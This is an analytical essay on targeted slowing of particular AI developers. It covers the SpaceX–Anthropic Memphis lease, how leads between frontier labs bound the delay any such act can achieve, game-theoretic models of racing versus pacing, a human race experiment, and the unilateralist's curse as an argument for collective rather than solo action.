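# When Safety-Motivated Actors May Act to Slow a Specific Rival AI Developer

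## What it means to slow one AI developer

In May 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, rented a whole data centre near Memphis to a competitor, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX could take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". According to Fortune (2026), the press release for the deal contained no such condition, and it was unclear whether the contract did.

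Taking the computers back for that reason would be *targeted slowing*, which is action meant to delay the AI work of one or a few named developers rather than the whole industry. People consider such action because they think advanced AI may do very great harm, and some developers agree. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A *safety-motivated actor* is a person, group, company or state whose stated main reason for acting is to reduce harm from AI.

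An act counts as targeted slowing if it is meant to delay a particular developer, even if it fails. A company that buys so many chips that a rival runs short is engaged in targeted slowing only if it bought them partly to cause that shortage. The term does not imply a good motive, since an actor who fears a developer may also stand to gain from that developer's trouble.

Musk's statements about the Memphis lease mix several motives. Musk, who had called Anthropic "evil" three months before signing, said in posts collected by the programmer Simon Willison that meetings with senior Anthropic staff had reassured him about the company's efforts to make Claude good for humanity. He also said that SpaceX had already moved its own training to a newer site. Willison remarked that Musk would presumably be the one to decide what harms humanity. Later that month Musk gave a commercial reason for wanting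 the machines back: SpaceX might need them "if compute gets super tight", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) described the deal as a blow against OpenAI, which is run by Musk's old adversary Sam Altman.

One fair test of a stated safety motive is how much acting on it would cost the actor. Here the cost would be large. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that renting computers to those two companies brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX could be worth up to $120.5 billion. If SpaceX gave up that income while it had computers to spare, its safety reason would be easier to believe than if it did so during a shortage. In any case,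 SpaceX could not act immediately. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that neither side may give notice before January 2027, and that 90 days' notice is required.

### What the term leaves out

A developer that outcompetes its rivals by offering a better model may slow them badly, because they lose the income that pays for research. Targeted slowing instead acts directly on a rival's ability to do research. The same act can be either one, depending on the motive. For example, a company may hire a rival's engineer because it has work for her, or because it wants the rival to lose her.

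Slowing the whole industry is a different aim from slowing one developer. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that in July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI in general if the need arose. But a rule that applies to every company can still slow only one. If only one company is near a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use for training, the ceiling constrains only that company, and whoever proposed it may have known that.

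Enforcing a general rule also stops particular developers. If a regulator halts one company's training run because the company skipped a test that the law requires of everybody, it is targeting the company for its conduct and would have halted any other company that did the same. But if the regulator overlooks the same breach by other companies, the enforcement begins to resemble targeted slowing.

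Finally, a developer may slow itself. Meta held back its Muse models for months, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026), while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a slowdown across the industry. A company that delays its own product must itself bear the disadvantages of the delay. An agreement to slow down together is also self-slowing for the companies that sign it. If they then tried to deny chips or staff to a company that refused to sign, that would be targeted slowing.

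### The frontier and the lead

The effects of slowing a developer depend largely on whether it is ahead of or behind its rivals. The *frontier* is the highest capability any developer has reached at a given time. The developer at the frontier is the *leader*, and a developer behind it is a *follower*. The *lead* is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability.

Suppose two companies work at the same pace and one leads by six months. If the leader stops for two months, the frontier stops advancing and the lead shrinks to four months. If the follower stops for two months, the frontier keeps advancing and the lead grows to eight. If the leader stops for a year, the follower catches up after six months and then advances the frontier itself. Real positions are harder to judge, since one model may be better at programming and another at science, and positions change fast.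 *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) counted Meta among the companies at the front in October 2026.

### What a developer depends on

A company at the frontier needs a great deal from other people, and each thing it needs gives somebody a means of slowing it.

| What the developer needs | Means of slowing it | Who can use them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Refusing to sell or rent; ending a lease; banning exports; opposing a building permit | Supplier, state, campaign group |
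| Skilled staff | Hiring people away; persuading them to resign; suing over what they take with them | Rival, campaign group, insider |
| Capital | Declining to invest; selling a stake; pressing other investors to leave | Funder, campaign group |
| Customers | Boycotting the product; cancelling contracts; barring public bodies from buying | Campaign group, state |
| Legal permission | Lobbying for a restriction; filing a complaint or a lawsuit; withholding a licence | Rival, campaign group, state |
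| Public trust | Publishing criticism; leaking documents; demonstrating | Campaign group, insider, rival |

Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a company's code or damaging its machines, can strike at more than one of these.

A frontier developer is probably most exposed through its supply of computing power. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, Anthropic had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power by October 2026 and would need more. In the spring, Axios described a severe shortage at the company. But a single supplier has limited ability to slow Anthropic. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge* pointed out that the company had spread its computing over Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. The same analyst distinguished capacity under contract from capacity with power and permits. A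 town that opposes a data centre can hold up a developer between those two stages, after the developer has already paid for the capacity.

States can go further by controlling exports. Semafor reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for controls on chip sales to China. Such controls are a borderline case of targeted slowing because they apply to a country rather than a company. They also mix safety and commercial interests, since they hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

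Money matters most when a company is young, because the first few investors can decide whether it exists. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it in October 2026, before it sold any shares to the public. Losing one investor at that point would have made little difference.

Rivals have sued OpenAI, so far with little success. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit over OpenAI's departure from its original nonprofit form (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A month later a federal judge dismissed a suit in which Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. The judge found that xAI had not adequately shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to take them (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*,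 2026). A failed suit can still occupy a company's managers and worry its investors, so we can't tell from these outcomes alone whether OpenAI lost any time.

Public trust matters mostly because it affects the developer's other needs. People who distrust a company may stop buying from it (the QuitGPT boycott of OpenAI relied on this), refuse to work for it, or oppose its next building.

### Who acts

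Suppose a cloud company stops renting computers to a developer whose next model many people fear. The developer loses the same computers no matter who caused this, but most people would want to know who did before judging it.

If the supplier decided alone, it used the freedom businesses normally have to choose their customers, within the limits of its contract. If a rival developer persuaded the supplier, the decision looks worse, because the rival profits from the delay and is probably building something just as dangerous. SpaceX is both a supplier and a rival to Anthropic, so Musk's condition is hard to assess.

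A campaign group that got the same result by protest has no competing product to sell. It can only persuade the supplier, which remains free to refuse, and it loses little if it turns out to be wrong. A funder might invest in the cloud company on the condition that it cuts off the developer. Funders have no obligation to invest, but those who care about safety are not always neutral between developers, since some have money in one and gain when another falls behind. Scott Alexander noted on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2022 that most of a $580 million investment in Anthropic had come from people drawn by its promise of greater caution.

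An insider might have sent the supplier the results of an alarming internal test. Insiders often know more about the danger than anyone outside, but unlike campaigners or competitors, they owe their employer loyalty and confidentiality. An insider can resign and speak in general terms without breaking either duty, but handing over documents may break both, so the contents have to justify it.

A state could order the supplier to stop. It can use force where the others cannot, and it can bind every developer alike, so people reasonably expect it to give reasons that a court can examine. The US government's dispute with Anthropic shows what this can involve. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he was ordering federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after Anthropic refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous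 weapons. The Department of War also labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". As Nolan recounts, a district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute concerned military and police uses, so it is a poor example of a safety-motivated actor. But it does show that a state can hurt a single developer well beyond the contracts it cancels. Anthropic told investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay buying or not to buy at all.

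In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI has an interest in this position because others might try to slow it, but the argument may still be sound.

### The debate of 2022, and the question now

Arguments about slowing one developer grew out of an older dispute over whether people who fear AI should try to slow it at all. In 2022, few of them were trying to. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared the situation to a world in which oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one friendly community. People worried about AI had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which employed many of the researchers working on AI safety.

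Alexander thought that hostility would backfire. A campaign to shame AI companies would most harm those that respond to shaming, and the lead would pass to those just behind, such as Facebook (now Meta), which cared less about safety. Regulation in the United States would not bind China. Alexander described the choice as one between superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, and admitted the dates were invented. A thirty-year gap might change the answer, because researchers could learn a great deal in that time. Alexander also argued that an open fight could destroy the goodwill that safety researchers relied on. The companies gave them money and access to their newest models, and most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work. Alexander was more willing to accept regulation that the companies supported.

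In December of that year, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) replied to this and other objections in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should attempt a particular kind of slowing, but thought that "probably" was the right first guess and that people had dismissed the idea without much thought. They were willing to take on the enormous task of making a superhuman machine safe, yet considered it hopeless to persuade others not to build one. Grace pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution, including nuclear power, human cloning and some medical research. Grace also objected to treating temporary delays as worthless.

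The two were partly discussing different things. Grace listed three senses of slowing AI: slowing progress in general, moving effort from dangerous work to safer work, and halting a category of work until there is good reason to think it safe. None of these singles out a company. The examples of restraint are similar. Human cloning, for instance, is rare because people in many countries condemn it, not because somebody stopped one laboratory. But Grace also listed means that can target one company, including sellers' choices about who gets computing power and policies by which one laboratory slows others, such as publishing less of its research.

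Alexander's first objection, by contrast, is mainly about selective pressure, and it bears directly on targeted slowing. It is a strong argument against slowing a careful leader when a careless company is close behind, but a much weaker one if the actor can put pressure on the careless company. Alexander doubted, though, that safety advocates had much influence over companies outside their own circle.

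By late 2026 the idea of slowing AI no longer seemed very strange. In June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke in favour of developers slowing down together, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will not do most of this alone. Meta, Alexander's example of a less careful follower, has reached the frontier and rejects a joint slowdown. If one or two refusals are enough to wreck a joint plan, its supporters have a new reason to consider slowing the companies that refused.

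### Three separate questions

Anyone considering such an act has to ask whether it would lower the risk from AI, whether it would be right, and whether it would be lawful, and the answers can differ. A public campaign against the most careful developer may be legal and still increase the risk if a careless rival takes the lead. Secretly wrecking a reckless developer's computers is a crime, whether or not it gives the world more time. An employee who resigns in protest may be doing the right thing but delay nothing, because the company fills the post within a month.

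Good intentions do not settle the legal question either. Constantin (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that, by September 2026, plaintiffs had sued four AI companies under antitrust law over their push to slow down together. The court can decide whether those companies broke competition law without deciding whether a slower pace would make anyone safer.

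## Whether slowing one developer lowers the overall risk

Slowing one developer can gain only a limited amount of time, because a follower takes over the frontier once the leader is delayed by more than its lead.

### How far the frontier can slip

Suppose the leader would reach some dangerous level of capability at time T, and the follower, which is L months behind, would reach it at T + L. If an actor delays the leader by d months, the leader reaches that level at T + d and the follower still reaches it at T + L. The level is therefore first reached d or L months later than it would have been, whichever is smaller, so the delay cannot exceed the lead. Slowing the follower does not change when the level is first reached, because the leader still reaches it at T.

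An actor who can slow several developers at once can delay the frontier for longer. The delay is limited by the gap between the leader and the nearest developer that nobody has slowed. If the leader and the second company both stop, for example, the frontier does not advance until the third company catches up. This is why a rule that binds every company can delay the frontier by years, while an action against one company may delay it by only weeks.

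All this assumes that the follower keeps its old pace. It might slow down, since followers learn a good deal from the leader's papers, products and leaks. The delay could then be longer than the lead. The follower might also speed up through *replacement*, in which other developers make up for what a slowed developer no longer does. The leader's customers may move to the follower and pay for its research. Investors may look for another company to back. If SpaceX took back the Memphis data centre from Anthropic, it could train its own models there or rent the machines to Google, which is already a tenant. Engineers who leave the leader may take what they know to the follower.

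If replacement speeds up the follower by s months, the frontier is delayed by d or L − s months, whichever is smaller. If s is greater than L, the follower reaches the dangerous level sooner than the leader would have if nobody had acted.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Slowing the leading developer can change who reaches the dangerous level first, as well as when. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% if a careful developer gets there first and 20% if a careless one does. Each month that the frontier is delayed lowers that chance by half a percentage point, because researchers and governments have longer to prepare. The leader is four months ahead.

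| What happens | Frontier slips by | Risk if the leader is the careful one | Risk if the leader is the careless one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 0 months | 10% | 20% |
| Leader delayed by 3 months | 3 months | 8.5% | 18.5% |
| Leader delayed by 6 months | 4 months | 18% | 8% |
| Leader delayed by 3 months, follower sped up by 3 | 1 month | 19.5% | 9.5% |

Putting the careless developer in the lead raises the risk by ten points, while the four months of delay lower it by only two. The delay alone would justify that change only if each month lowered the risk by more than two and a half points.

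In the second row, delaying a careful leader by three months leaves it in front and lowers the risk. A five-month delay nearly doubles the risk, and few actors can control how much delay they cause. The last row shows that when engineers quit the leader, the effect depends on where they go. If their departure only delays the leader by three months, it stays ahead. If they also join the follower and save it three months, the follower wins, finishing only a month later than the leader would have if they had stayed.

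The half point per month is the least certain figure here. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe an argument that suggests it is too high, although they oppose the racing that the argument supports. Much safety research may depend on having advanced systems to study, and perhaps to do some of the research. If so, slowing the frontier also slows safety work, and a month of delay achieves little. But laws, inspections and public understanding also take time to develop, and not all of them need a better model.

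Assuming that the first developer to reach the dangerous level determines all of the risk is also a simplification. If each developer that reaches it adds its own risk, slowing a careless follower lowers the total even though the leader gets there just as soon. How much this matters depends on the kind of danger. If the first such system causes a catastrophe, the second developer's conduct is irrelevant. If the danger is that criminals will misuse whichever system has the weakest safeguards, a careless follower may add more risk than the leader.

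### How large the leads were in late 2026

In November 2026 neither of the two best public models had a clear lead. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI merges many tests into one scale. The order differs on other measures. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, though they thought it was bad at software engineering.

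Gaps in index scores can be converted into rough amounts of time. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or a little more than one point a month. Before the November releases, OpenAI led Anthropic by 166 to 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At Epoch AI's rate, that lead is about seven weeks of progress. On software engineering alone, Anthropic led by 167 to 164, or about two and a half months if those scores rise at the same pace. These gaps are hardly larger than the measurement error. Epoch AI's 90% range for o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, is more than three points wide.

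So stopping only OpenAI or only Anthropic that autumn would probably have delayed the frontier by weeks. At half a point a month, even a two-month delay lowers the risk by one point. For a larger reduction, the actor would have had to stop both companies, and then Google's progress would have limited the delay, with Meta not far behind.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, further limit what slowing one developer can achieve. The best of them trail the best closed models by months rather than years, so even stopping every closed developer would gain a few months at most if the makers of open models continued. Open models also make it easier to replace a slowed developer, because followers can build on them without permission, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

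These figures are all for public models, and a company may have a much better model that it hasn't released. This also matters when choosing how to slow a developer, because cutting off its sales may cost it a lot of money without delaying its research. *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its Fable and Mythos models from all users after the US government intervened over a jailbreak, a way of getting round the models' safeguards. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons. The company could still develop its next models, and five months later a newer Fable was at or near the top of the rankings.

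### When rivals slow down of their own accord

The calculations above assume that the follower doesn't react to what the leader does. Real companies watch each other closely, and if the leader slows down, its rival may slow down too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when this would happen between two firms that care only about profit.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development from zero (a pause) to one (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A *safety threshold*, representing the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed slower than that of a racing firm. There is no danger while the more capable firm's capability (the frontier) is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any time, and becomes more likely the further the frontier is above the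 threshold. If the frontier is already above the threshold when a pause begins, the danger continues until the threshold catches up.

A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about harm to everyone else.

In the *racing* pattern, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the *pacing* pattern, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader goes no further than a chosen distance above the threshold and then waits. Once the firms are level and the threshold has caught up with them, both advance at the same speed as the threshold. If the threshold is too far below them, waiting for it is not worthwhile, so they race instead.

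Which pattern can last depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure this danger by the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as profitable as it is under the real, changing risk. Let g be the speed of the threshold, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which its profit shrinks as the rival's capability grows.

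- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone. Permanent pacing is not.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

A racing firm gains capability faster than a pacing firm by 1 − g. If both firms race, each keeps only α − β of the benefit, because its rival's progress reduces its profit. If only one firm slows down, it gives up the whole α. Between the two cut-offs, therefore, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither wants to slow down if its rival won't.

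In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, which gives cut-offs of 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, and the leader is exactly at the threshold with a small lead. If the follower will join it in pacing after catching up, the leader benefits from slowing down. But if the follower will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 by slowing until the follower catches up and 0.3448 by racing at once, both relative to its initial profit. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to start a race that neither firm wants. Faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain.

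Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm sees its rival's work only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races then has the length of the delay before anyone can respond. If the threshold moves at half speed and the delay is six months, the racing firm gains a lasting lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Pacing fails at low danger whatever the delay, survives any delay at high danger, and in the middle range survives only if the delay is short enough. To reduce the problem, they suggest letting outsiders such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models, follow a company's internal progress.

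No one in this model can obstruct anyone else, so its implications for targeted slowing have to be inferred. Risk depends only on the frontier, so slowing the follower does not directly lower the risk and could even raise it. Fudenberg and Koh observe that when the follower slows down, the leader becomes less willing to stop and wait. Presumably the same would happen if someone else slowed the follower.

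A hostile act could also destroy a working arrangement. Firms can sustain pacing if each would respond to the other's departure from it by racing permanently. A firm that loses chips or engineers to a rival's manoeuvre may well conclude that the rival has started to race, and start racing too.

A more worrying effect of targeted slowing is that it would make developers less open. If outsiders attack whichever company seems to be ahead, the leader has good reason to hide its progress. Rivals then go longer without seeing each other's work, which makes voluntary restraint harder. This would happen even if every attacker had excellent motives. Some writers hope that states could enforce restraint by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, but such threats also require each side to know what the other is doing.

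An older model suggests, by contrast, that secrecy can make a race safer. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), each team decides once how much care to take, and taking more care slows it down. Disaster is more likely if the winning team took less care. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the teams in this model skimp on safety under competitive pressure, and that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes this worse. A team that can see a rival just ahead knows that taking less care might win it the race.

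The two results differ because each player in the older model moves only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, a firm that discovers cheating can respond, and the prospect of that response deters the other firm from cheating. AI companies release new systems every few months and respond to one another constantly, which is a reason to prefer the newer model. But if a single system were to decide the contest, the older model would better describe the final period before that system arrived.

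### Whether falling behind makes developers reckless

In their model, which is about states rather than companies, Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners is strongest when rivals are nearly level. If that is right, the second row of the table above is too optimistic. Delaying a careful leader by three months leaves it only one month ahead, and with a rival that close it may not stay careful, which would raise the 10% figure.

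Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) looked for this effect in people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more that round, whatever the other player did. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

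A winner who had played Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group, of losing all earnings from the game. The chance was half as large for a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds, and losers did not face this risk.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. People's general taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict how they played either.

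The finding in the paper's title came from a search through the data afterwards, and it is fragile. In one of the two fullest statistical models, each further step ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, which was barely significant (p = 0.048). In the other, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). Both estimates apply only when both players in a pair had just chosen Safe. In simpler models, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. Cause and effect are hard to separate here because choosing Unsafe is how a player gets ahead.

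The same search produced much firmer evidence that people were far more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the simpler models, the odds more than doubled. This result may be more useful for targeted slowing, because it suggests that a careless developer makes others less careful as well as being dangerous itself, and that restraining it early would help.

It is doubtful how far any of this applies to companies. The participants stood to earn a few pounds over about twenty minutes. They had no boards, regulators or reputations to consider, and Unsafe play endangered only the player who chose it, whereas a failure at a real developer could harm everybody. Fernández Domingos and Han also did not deliberately set any player back, so we can't infer from the experiment how a company would react to a rival or campaigner who had deliberately slowed it. The company might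 cut its safety tests to make up time, or it might decide that the attack was a response to its carelessness and become more careful.

### Sparing the careful, slowing the careless

In 2023 Zach Stein-Perlman, who had studied ways to slow AI, warned, as Alexander had, that some of them would slow the wrong developers. A careful developer can still cause a catastrophe, but it is more likely than others to slow down when its systems become dangerous, to accept the sacrifices needed to make them safe, and to release them cautiously. If somebody slows that developer now, it will no longer be in front when its caution would matter most.

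Stein-Perlman applied the same reasoning to voluntary pauses. A month is most useful shortly before dangerous systems arrive, when researchers have nearly dangerous ones to study and politicians can see what is at stake. A careful leader that pauses years too early uses up its lead before that period. Stein-Perlman thought this was true even of a joint pause by all the leading laboratories, if it came too soon. Slowing the leaders also brings more companies close to the frontier, which makes it harder to get them all to agree.

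This argument rested partly on a judgement about the companies of that time. Stein-Perlman thought it lucky that the leading laboratories, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and perhaps Anthropic, were safety-conscious. Anyone who uses the argument today has to make that judgement again, because the whole result depends on it. In the illustration, an actor who slows the careful developer, mistaking it for the careless one, raises the risk from 10% to 18% while believing that it has fallen from 20% to 8%.

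The warning against slowing careful developers also implies that slowing careless followers could lower the overall risk. This wouldn't delay the frontier, but a wider lead would give a careful leader time to pause. Suppose the careful leader is four months ahead, and an actor slows the careless follower by six months, widening the lead to ten. If the leader then spends six months on safety before the last dangerous step, it still arrives first and the risk falls from 10% to 7%.

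One situation that Roussel and colleagues describe, which they call Subversion, shows how the extra room might be useful. The leading state fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, so it pauses. The state behind sees a small chance of overtaking it, so it races. The leader's caution gives the less cautious state an opening. Roussel and colleagues do not consider interference, but slowing the state behind would narrow that opening.

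The leader may not use the extra time for safety. In the illustration it already had a four-month lead, and if it wasn't going to spend those months on safety, six more may not change its mind. It may want to keep the lead as a margin for error, since a leader seldom knows exactly how far ahead it is. It may also want to keep the lead because it is profitable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader sometimes prefers to keep racing and hold on to its lead, even though this raises the risk of disaster.

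Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that anyone who races has two priorities, to slow competitors and to avoid slowing down. By that standard, a leader that holds back a rival while continuing at full speed is racing, whatever it says about safety. They also argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. So a leader that wants others to slow its rivals for the sake of safety should say beforehand when it will pause, for how long, and who will check that it has.

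The strategy is harder still because the leading developers are so close together. If a careless company is three months behind the leader and another is three and a half months behind, stopping the first widens the lead by only two weeks. With four or more companies near the frontier, an actor would have to slow several of them to widen the lead meaningfully.

A developer that is behind can also choose to reduce the competitive pressure on the leader. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any project that shared its values, took safety seriously, and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. The charter suggested that this might apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

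A promise by OpenAI to stop competing with a leading project and help it instead would not delay frontier AI development, and the help might even speed it up. It would give the leader one fewer close rival and more people to work on safety, without sabotage, lawsuits or boycotts. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides whether the other project deserves the help. Two companies could both make this promise and never have to stop competing if each considered itself the more careful.

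## The unilateralist's curse: why one's own judgment is not enough

OpenAI's charter leaves OpenAI to judge its own rivals, and anyone who wants to slow a developer has to make a similar judgement. Even an honest and well-informed actor can get it wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that the danger of a mistake grows with the number of actors who could make it. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the step happens more often than it should. The paper calls this the *unilateralist's curse*.

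"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" includes the example of rabbits in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century many people could have brought wild rabbits there, and hardly anyone did. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

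### How the curse works

Suppose several agents all want what is best for everyone, and any of them can take a certain step without the others' consent. The step has a true value V, which is positive if it would do more good than harm. Nobody knows V, so each agent estimates it. Each estimate has a random error that is independent of the others and equally likely to be positive or negative. Each agent takes the step if its estimate is positive.

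Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. If V is negative, a given agent mistakes the step for a good one with probability 1 − F(−V). The probability that at least one of N agents makes this mistake and acts is 1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An agent acts only if its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. With five agents, the chance that someone acts is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. Agents in the larger group judge just as well individually, and the average of their estimates becomes more accurate as the group grows. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the truth in a larger group.

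If ten organisations could each cut off a careful developer, and doing so would increase the risk from AI, at least one will probably do it, even if each has an 84% chance of judging correctly.

The curse is weaker if the step needs more than one actor. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups campaigning for AI systems that may have minds, discusses a step that any two groups could take together. If at least two of the ten organisations had to judge the step good before anyone could take it, the chance of a mistake would fall from 82% to 49%. A boycott fails unless many customers join it, but a large supplier can end a lease alone, and an insider can leak a file alone. Wrongly ending a lease is less serious than wrongly leaking a file, because the supplier can renew the lease.

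The problem also occurs in reverse, when any one agent can block a step. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. The agent with the lowest estimate of a proposal's value then decides the outcome, so good proposals fail too often. A joint pause that needs the consent of every leading AI company has the same weakness. The table shows how five agents fare under different rules, with the same errors as before.

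| How five agents decide | Step worth −1 goes ahead | Step worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | Almost 100% |
| Anyone may block | Almost 0% | 42% |
| One agent, chosen beforehand, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* for people who act for the common good in such situations. Under it, each person should become less willing to act or to block action alone, by enough to remove the bias the group would otherwise have. They describe three ways to do this.

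The simplest remedy is to deliberate together, sharing evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. A cloud company that wants to end a developer's lease would show its evidence to others who know the field, and ideally to the developer, which may have a good explanation for an alarming test result. The digital minds essay illustrates how much this could help. If ten organisations each misjudge a step 10% of the time, the chance that all ten get it right is 35%. If criticism from colleagues and outsiders cut the error rate to 3%, that chance would rise to 74%.

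Talking has limits, however. An actor may not know who else is considering the same step, and some evidence is dangerous to share. People who have seen all the evidence often still disagree. Consulting the developer's competitors may also create antitrust risk.

An agent can also discount its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if nobody else acts, so it should ask how good the step is likely to be if everyone else who could take it has decided against it. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly bid below their own estimates, because winning means that everyone else thought the item was worth less.

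Bostrom and colleagues calculated how large the discount should be if the true values of possible steps also follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. For four agents, the threshold of 1 cuts the chance that someone takes a step worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while a step worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

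Someone planning to slow a developer would therefore ask why others in the same position have not done so. If several cloud companies supply the developer and only one wants to cut it off, that company may have misread the evidence. But the others' inaction is weaker evidence of a mistake than it is in the model. They may need the income, have contracts they cannot break, or not know what the first company knows. An insider who alone has seen a test result learns almost nothing from other people's silence.

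The digital minds essay adds that taking a step long before anyone else would have is some evidence of acting too early. This matters for slowing AI because, as Stein-Perlman warned, a delay can come too soon to be useful.

Finally, an agent can keep its own opinion but leave the decision to a group or an institution. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, since it leaves only one person's errors to worry about. More practically, they suggest three rules:

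- Follow existing laws and customs, if they would prevent the problem when everyone followed them.
- Hold a majority vote among those able to act, and accept the result.
- If a vote is impossible, act only if you expect that a majority would have approved.

Scientists have done something like this before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

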